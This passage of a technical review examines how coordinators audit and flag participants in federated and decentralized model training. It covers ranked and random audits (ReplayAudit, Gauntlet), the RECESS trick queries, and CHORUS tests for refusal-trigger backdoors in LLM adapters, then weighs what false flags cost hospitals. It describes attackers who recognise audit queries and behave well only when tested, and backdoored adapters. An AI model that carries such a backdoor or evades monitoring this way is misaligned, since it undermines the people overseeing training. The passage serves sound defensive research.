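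Skipped updates probably rank low because the score measures how far an update's length is from the median. Multiplying the learning rate by four makes an update roughly four times as long, which puts it three typical lengths above the median. A skipped update has a length of zero, which is only one typical length below the median and may be within the normal variation during training. In the 46-audit plan, the auditor checks the top 15 steps, finds nothing, and has to rely on 31 random audits of the other 85.

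A larger experiment, with 200 steps and a 7-billion-parameter model, gave similar results. Over three runs, the top 15% of the ranking contained 9 of 15 steps with a raised learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. The run with that one skipped update needed 33 audits, compared with 74 for random selection and 92 for the ranked plan in the other two runs. A quite poor ranking can therefore still help, as long as it puts at least one tampered step near the top.

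The main limitation is that Xia and colleagues set the number of audits using their knowledge of which steps they had tampered with. An auditor wouldn't have this information and could plan for the wrong kind of tampering. If it prepared for a raised learning rate and ran 12 ranked audits, but the company had skipped five updates, it would have an 11% chance of selecting a skipped update, compared with 48% for 12 random audits. The company also reports the numbers used for the ranking and could smooth them, though the auditor would notice if it reran one of the altered steps.

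In ReplayAudit, the auditor needs to find only one false step, because that is enough to reject the company's work. A coordinator that finds one dishonest participant still has 19 to look for. Its ranking would need to put most of the dishonest participants near the top, which is a harder requirement.

### Random tests in a live system

Gauntlet is a practical example of rationed testing. Lidin and colleagues built it to train language models with unvetted volunteers. Its first large run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, and anyone could join through a public blockchain and earn tokens for useful updates.

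Besides checking arrival times and formats, Gauntlet measures whether a volunteer's copy of the model has fallen out of step. Each volunteer sends two parameter values from every block of the model, and the coordinator computes

$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{coordinator}} - \theta_i^{\text{volunteer}}\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of values and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Gauntlet moves parameters up or down by exactly $\alpha$ each round, so the score gives a rough idea of how many rounds behind a volunteer is. A volunteer fails if it scores above 3.

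The cut-off is more lenient than it sounds. A score of 3 means three missed rounds only if every parameter moved in the same direction in every round. If the directions were random, the moves would partly cancel out, and the score would not pass 3 until the volunteer was about 15 rounds behind.

Each failed check multiplies part of the volunteer's overall score by 0.75, so four failures in a row reduce that part to 32% of its original value. This lowers the volunteer's pay and can exclude its updates from the average without a loss test. Gauntlet always runs the quick checks on the 15 volunteers whose updates currently count, so the participants that could do the most damage are checked whether or not they look suspicious.

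Each round, Gauntlet runs the loss tests on only five volunteers and ranks them by how much their updates improve the model. The raw improvements vary too much between rounds to compare directly, so Gauntlet combines the rankings over time using a rating system like those for chess players. It also checks whether each update helps more on the data assigned to that volunteer than on other data. Over many rounds, a volunteer that copies someone else's update should show no such advantage.

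Gauntlet picks five volunteers to test each round at random, without using the quick checks. This suits its purpose because it pays everyone according to a rating, so it needs to test honest volunteers too. But it tests dishonest volunteers no more often than honest ones. At five random tests a round, each member of the invented population would be tested once every 200 rounds on average.

In a simulation with three volunteers, the ratings soon separated one that processed twice the usual data from one that had fallen three rounds behind. The 1.2-billion-parameter model also did about as well as a conventionally trained model on three standard benchmarks. Neither result shows how many dishonest volunteers took part or how many the tests caught. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected and that one extreme update could do damage before the volunteer's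 score falls. They limit that damage by scaling all updates to the same length.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet for a model 60 times as large. On average, 24.4 volunteers were active in each round and 16.9 of them contributed to the model, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different volunteers contributed over the run. If the coordinator again tested five volunteers a round, it tested each active volunteer about every five rounds, so the choice of whom to test mattered far less than it would among 1,000. Gauntlet leaves out weak updates as well as dishonest ones and keeps a few volunteers in reserve, so the gap between active and contributing volunteers does not show how many were dishonest.

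### What the test can be

Rerunning a participant's training is the most thorough kind of test, but the coordinator has to decide how closely the results must match. Xia and colleagues require them to be identical to the last bit, because a dishonest company could otherwise add up many small deviations, each within the allowed tolerance. The results matched exactly for all 2,100 steps they reran, but only with matching hardware and software. Su and colleagues accept a limited difference, which seems more realistic when participants use different devices.

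*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a test that checks less, for groups of about 5 to 50 organisations. The coordinator checks the gradient that a participant's model produces on a secret batch of data, so the participant cannot prepare the answer in advance. This can reveal a participant that has tampered with its copy of the model, but it doesn't certify the training. The test also measured response times, but these did not prove reliable.

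An earlier approach was to send participants a trick question. In RECESS, which Yan, Zhang and colleagues, in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, presented in 2023, the coordinator takes a participant's last update, shortens it to length 1 and turns it slightly. It sends the result back as if it were the group's combined update and looks at the reply. An honest participant should keep moving towards what its own data support, even if those data are unusual. An attacker that calculates its update from other participants' updates should respond more erratically. The coordinator scores the reply $g'$ to the query $g$ by

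$$\text{abnormality} = -\frac{\cos(g, g')}{\|g'\|}$$

A positive value means the reply points away from the query. Among such replies, the formula wrongly gives longer, more harmful ones lower scores. The longer version of *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (2023) fixes this by multiplying by the length when the cosine is negative.

RECESS queries every participant without ranking them first, and the model makes no progress during a query round. Yan and colleagues report that ten query rounds are enough in most cases. But they also tested attackers that try to recognise the queries and behave well when they receive one. On handwriting data, with a detection frequency of 10, accuracy was 79.8% against ordinary attackers and 34.6% against the evasive ones. Raising the frequency to 200 increased accuracy against the evasive attackers to 80.1%.

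RECESS also failed to stop a backdoor whose attackers scaled up their updates. The backdoor worked every time on both data sets tested, unless the coordinator also combined updates with the median. This may be because a participant that trains steadily on poisoned data can be as consistent as an honest one. The main results are model accuracies, so they do not show how many honest participants the queries wrongly implicated.

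Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, do report error rates. Their method, CHORUS, tests adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that participants train while the language model stays fixed. It looks for backdoors that make the model refuse any request containing a secret trigger word. The training has no coordinator, so each participant tests the adapters its neighbours send, but a coordinator could run similar tests.

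CHORUS combines two tests, neither of which requires knowing the real trigger:

- The tester shows the model an example in which a request with some arbitrary odd word gets a refusal. It then sends new requests containing that word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal far more readily than a clean one, and a refusal rate above 25% counts against it. The participants that received the adapter then vote.
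- The tester collects refusals that the adapter tends to produce and measures how much more likely each becomes after the model has seen it in an example. A phrase that the adapter has memorised was already likely, so its probability barely changes. The tester compares this change with the change in its own adapter.

In the main experiment, with 16 participants and one attacker, the first test caught 90.3% of the backdoored adapters on its own, and the second caught 91.8% on its own. Together they caught all of them and rejected only 0.1% of honest adapters. Across two language models and two data sets, CHORUS caught every backdoored adapter and rejected between 0.1% and 4.7% of honest ones. These results are very good, especially since participants' data were strongly skewed. But the tests look specifically for refusals, so they would probably miss a backdoor that makes the model give false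 answers.

Ranking participants first reduces wrongful rejections, even with a test this accurate. At the highest of these error rates, testing all 980 honest participants in the invented population would wrongly reject about 46 of them each round. Testing 50 of the 66 flagged participants, chosen at random, would include about 38 honest ones and wrongly reject fewer than two, assuming the test makes no more mistakes on unusual data than on ordinary data.

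## What a false flag costs

In the invented population, the threshold flags 66 participants, 50 of whom are honest. The harm from these mistakes depends on what the coordinator does with flagged participants.

If a flag leads to a test, the coordinator pays for the computing. The participant may have to help, for example by rerunning part of its training, and the whole group waits if training pauses. If a flag lowers the participant's weight, as in *FLARE*, the model fits the people represented in that participant's data less well. Excluding the participant removes its data altogether, which can make the model worse for everyone, and the participant may also lose access to the model.

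The people whose data is used usually have no say in how participants are scored. A specialist clinic's patients will probably never learn that a coordinator flagged their clinic. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that excluding participants with rare data creates a feedback loop that further marginalises underrepresented groups. In the earlier example of ten clinics, the specialist's update would grow from +0.81 to +0.90 once the model had settled without that clinic's data, making the clinic look even more suspicious.

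### What hospitals lose

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured what happens when a small group of hospitals loses a member. The study used 54,214 training runs on three medical data sets, each divided by the patients' hospital or region.

| Data set | Task | Members | Largest member | Smallest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-Heart-Disease | Detect heart disease | 4 | Cleveland, 199 patients (41%) | Switzerland, 30 (6%) |
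| Fed-TCGA-BRCA | Predict breast cancer survival | 6 | US Northeast, 248 patients (29%) | Canada, 40 (5%) |
| Fed-ISIC2019 | Classify skin lesions | 6 | Centre 0, 9,930 images (53%) | Centre 5, 351 (2%) |

Malkani compared plain averaging with seven robust combining rules, including the median and Krum. These rules don't flag anyone, but the study's controls show what an exclusion would cost. For each hospital, there are three kinds of run: one in which every hospital is honest, one in which that hospital attacks, and one in which it is absent. The other hospitals train on the same batches in all three, except under an attack that uses random noise. The total change in performance therefore splits into two parts:

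$$M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{honest}} = (M_{\text{absent}} - M_{\text{honest}}) + (M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{absent}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the hospital's honest data. The other participants suffer the same loss if the coordinator wrongly excludes the hospital. The second bracket is the damage from the attack itself.

When centre 0 attacked on the skin data, performance under the unweighted median fell by 11.3 percentage points, 7.5 from the missing data and 3.8 from the attack. On the heart data, losing Cleveland or Hungary lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points under the unweighted robust rules, while the attack changed it by between +0.3 and −2.6 points. Without the controls, the defences would have appeared to fail.

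Losing small hospitals harms the others much less. With plain, equally weighted averaging on the skin data, removing two centres lowered performance by 13.1 points on average if centre 0 was one of them and by only 0.8 points if it wasn't.

Excluding a hospital can reduce model performance far more on that hospital's own patients. Malkani tested models trained without a hospital on that hospital's patients. They scored up to 34.4 points lower on the heart data and up to 42.0 points lower on the skin data than models trained with the hospital. The largest drop on the cancer data was 14.9 points, for Europe, but this figure is unreliable because Europe's test data include only two deaths.

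These are the worst cases across hospitals and combining rules. They also assume that an excluded hospital uses the model the others trained, although a hospital with enough patients might do better training its own. Still, an overall average can hide such losses. If a group with 4% of all patients loses 25 points, the average falls by one point.

The study also shows which participants lose influence when nobody is attacking. On the heart data, the unweighted median gave Switzerland 49% of an equal share of influence. On the skin data, the larger centres sent the more distant updates, so the median cut centre 0's influence to 48% of an equal share. Performance fell from 49.6% with plain averaging to 44.3% with the median. The most unusual-looking participant is therefore not always the smallest, and reducing its weight can lower performance for the whole group.

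Because centre 0 has more than half of the images, weighting the median by sample count let it determine the model alone. Performance on centre 1's patients fell from 74.3% to 43.1%. All these models were simple and linear, and larger models might respond differently.

### Losses in other experiments

Some systems deliberately give more influence to participants for whom the model performs poorly. In q-fair federated learning, each participant multiplies its update by a power of its own loss, so those with the highest loss tend to send the longest updates. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the coordinator screens such updates by length. Across four data sets and seven attacks, an existing method rejected 22% to 36% of honest updates from the fifth of participants with the highest loss. It caught only 61% to 69% of malicious updates.

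The paper's own method, FUSE, uses a small trusted data set to check whether an update could have come from a plausible mix of classes. It rejected at most 9.7% of the high-loss honest updates and caught 86% to 99.8% of the malicious ones. But FUSE has a quota of four rejections a round. Under one stealthy attack on news articles, it missed every attacker and used its quota on honest participants, rejecting 68% of the high-loss updates.

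In a further test on handwritten digits, Sun and colleagues kept this quota while reducing the number of attackers from four to zero. The share of the intended fairness weighting that remained after screening fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case. Accuracy barely changed, so a coordinator that watched only accuracy would have missed the drop.

*FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) tested the removal of an honest participant late in training. Its method tries to erase a participant's past contribution by setting some of the model's weights to zero. After 2 to 5 rounds of further training, accuracy was 0 to 2 points lower than before on general test images and 5 to 15 points lower on the removed participant's own images.

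The drop probably understates what a specialist clinic would lose, because participants' data were either identically distributed or moderately skewed, so the others held similar images. However, the model had trained on the participant's images and partly memorised them. Some of the drop may only reflect the loss of that memorisation, which would not harm anyone.

Leaving dishonest participants in the group can hurt minorities too. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), the F1 score for the rarer class was 0.722 without an attack and 0.030 under attack with plain averaging. A robust combining rule raised it to 0.393, recovering about half of the loss. Any estimate of the harm prevented by excluding a participant should include such losses.

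### Whether participants leave

Participants might also leave after unfair sanctions, but there seems to be no published measurement of real participants doing so. Kim and colleagues provide a model and a simulation instead. In the model, a participant's payoff is

$$U = V - \alpha D$$

where $V$ is its benefit from taking part, $\alpha$ is the strength of sanctions and $D$ is its exposure to them. It leaves if taking part is no longer worth its private costs.

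If false flags count towards $D$, honest participants with unusual data have the most reason to leave. In the invented population, the threshold flags 2% of ordinary honest participants and 40% of those with unusual data. With a benefit of 3 and a sanction of 10, the expected payoff is 2.8 for an ordinary participant and −1 for one with unusual data.

One departure can also lead to others, because a model trained by fewer participants may be less useful to those who remain. Kim and colleagues show that participation can have a tipping point, below which it keeps falling without further sanctions in what they call a "domino exit".

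In their simulation, making sanctions five times as strong reduced participation only from 63.7% to 63.2%. But the simulation used invented payoffs and only two types of participant, honest and gaming. It therefore had no minority of honest participants who were often falsely flagged, the group most likely to leave.

Kim and colleagues also state that the sanction needed to deter harmful gaming is never higher than the sanction at which useful cooperation stops being worthwhile. Their proof doesn't establish this. Suppose gaming brings a gain of 10, useful cooperation brings a gain of 1, and each adds one unit of exposure to sanctions. Deterring gaming then takes a sanction of 10, but cooperation stops being worthwhile at 1.

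Malkani's results measure one incentive to stay, but not whether hospitals actually leave. A hospital that would lose 30 points on its own patients by leaving has a strong reason to put up with an unfair flag. But under the size-weighted median on the skin data, the five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving.

### When exclusion without a test pays

Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged participant is dishonest, $H$ the harm that excluding a dishonest participant prevents, and $W$ the harm of wrongly excluding an honest one. Excluding without a test is better than doing nothing if

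$$pH > (1-p)W, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{W}{H+W}$$

In the invented population, 16 of the 66 flagged participants are dishonest, so $p$ is 0.24. Excluding flagged participants is worthwhile only if $H$ is more than about three times $W$.

Malkani's results for plain averaging can serve as rough values for the two harms. $W$ is the loss when an honest hospital is absent, and $H$ is the damage when a dishonest hospital attacks, compared with when it is absent. The last column gives the value of $p$ above which excluding a hospital is better than keeping it.

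| Hospital | Weighting | $W$ (points) | $H$ (points) | Break-even $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | Equal | 8.2 | 7.2 | 53% |
| Cleveland | By size | 1.9 | 15.7 | 11% |
| Hungary | Equal | 12.8 | 3.0 | 81% |
| Hungary | By size | 1.9 | 12.6 | 13% |
| US Northeast | Equal | 3.8 | 18.8 | 17% |
| US Northeast | By size | 3.5 | 25.8 | 12% |
| Skin centre 0 | Equal | 10.6 | 8.5 | 55% |
| Skin centre 0 | By size | 15.9 | 17.6 | 47% |

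With $p$ at 24%, exclusion would do more good than harm in four of the eight cases. These figures include only losses at the other hospitals, and including losses for the excluded hospital's own patients would usually raise the break-even value. The attack damage is an average over several attacks, and a backdoor could do serious harm that accuracy doesn't measure.

Excluding a participant helps less if the coordinator already uses a robust combining rule. Under centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the model, the model lost only 1.2 points when Cleveland attacked but 19.0 points when Cleveland was removed. The break-even value is then 94%. Malkani left clipping on after removing Cleveland, which may have added to the loss, but the difference is still very large.

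The same formula can set the threshold for flagging. The coordinator should lower the threshold only while the additional participants this flags are likely enough to be dishonest. Suppose a lower threshold in the invented population would flag another 32 participants, two of them dishonest. For these 32, $p$ is 6%, so excluding them is worthwhile only if $H$ is more than 15 times $W$. Averaging over all 98 flagged participants would give a $p$ of 18% and make the lower threshold look much better than it is.

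### When to test first

Suppose a test costs $c$, catches a share $d$ of dishonest participants and wrongly fails a share $a$ of honest ones. The coordinator excludes only those that fail. Testing is better than ignoring the flag if

$$p\,d\,H > (1-p)\,a\,W + c$$

and better than excluding immediately if

$$(1-p)(1-a)\,W > p\,(1-d)\,H + c$$

The left side of the second condition is the harm that testing spares honest participants. The right side is the harm from dishonest participants that pass the test, plus the resources needed to run it.

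With a test that catches 90% of dishonest participants and fails 5% of honest ones, the two policies have these average results in the invented population:

| Policy | Dishonest participants removed | Honest participants removed | Honest with unusual data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all 66 | 16 of 20 | 50 of 980 | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Test all 66, exclude those that fail | 14.4 of 20 | 2.5 of 980 | 1.6 of 80 (2%) |

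Compared with excluding everyone flagged, testing lets 1.6 more dishonest participants stay but keeps 47.5 more honest ones. If the burden of a test is a tenth that of a wrongful exclusion, testing is the best policy when $H$ is between about 0.6 and 26 times $W$. The coordinator should ignore the flags if $H$ is below that range and exclude everyone flagged if a missed attacker would do enough harm to put $H$ above it. The range narrows as tests become more burdensome.

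This calculation assumes that the test is equally accurate for all honest participants. If the test data contain no cases like theirs, all 32 unusual participants might fail. The test would then remove about 33 honest participants instead of 2.5, and much of the benefit would disappear.

Testing also takes time. With 50 tests a round, 16 of the 66 participants have to wait, and about four of those 16 are dishonest. The coordinator could leave the updates from all 16 out of the model for one round, which harms an honest participant much less than permanent exclusion.

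### Re-testing, temporary measures and appeals

A second test can protect honest participants that failed the first by chance. If the coordinator excludes only participants that fail both tests, and the errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%. In the example, the expected number of honest participants removed falls from 2.5 to about 0.1, but the coordinator runs about 17 more tests and catches about 1.4 fewer dishonest participants.

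If a participant fails a test because of its data, repeating the same test doesn't help. When Kim and colleagues audited more participants, random error fell, but they still wrongly placed one borderline pattern of gaming above their risk threshold. A second test should therefore use different data or a different method, such as having a doctor review some of the records.

Temporary exclusion shortens both the harm to honest participants and the protection against dishonest ones. If both shrink by the same proportion, the break-even value of $p$ stays the same. Temporary exclusion is most useful when the coordinator uses the time to run a test.

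Some reputation systems restore a participant's reputation without a test. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every participant in a round that makes the model worse loses reputation, and successful rounds gradually restore it. If a bad round halved a participant's reputation and each good round raised it by 5%, recovery would take 15 good rounds. It could take much longer in practice, because the coordinator is less likely to select participants with low reputations.

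*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) reports a 500-epoch simulation in which a participant that began to behave well reached the average reputation of good participants around epoch 360, while one that began to behave badly fell to the level of bad participants by about epoch 260. If both changed at the same time, gaining reputation took about 100 epochs longer than losing it. A participant that loses its reputation through a false flag might regain it just as slowly.

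*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a reputation score meant to avoid punishing rejected participants too heavily. The score takes into account how close a participant's update was to the median, as well as whether the filter accepted it. This should help participants that narrowly fail. But those the filter rejects consistently still end up with almost no reputation, so the method offers little to a specialist clinic.

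Appeals are rarer. *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* (2023) lets participants file a dispute if auditors report a reputation score that differs from the official record. A participant that wins receives compensation, and the dishonest auditors lose their deposit. But a participant cannot use this process to argue that the auditors misjudged its update.

A false verdict of malice would be serious because it halves a participant's reputation. Afterwards, an update whose accuracy is one standard deviation above the previous average earns back only 0.01. A participant that fell from 0.8 to 0.4 would need 40 such updates to recover, and one with unusual data might rarely score above average. A more useful appeal would let the participant submit evidence that the coordinator did not have, such as a sample of records for an independent reviewer. This would reveal some private data,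 and no experiment seems to have measured how many false flags it would correct.
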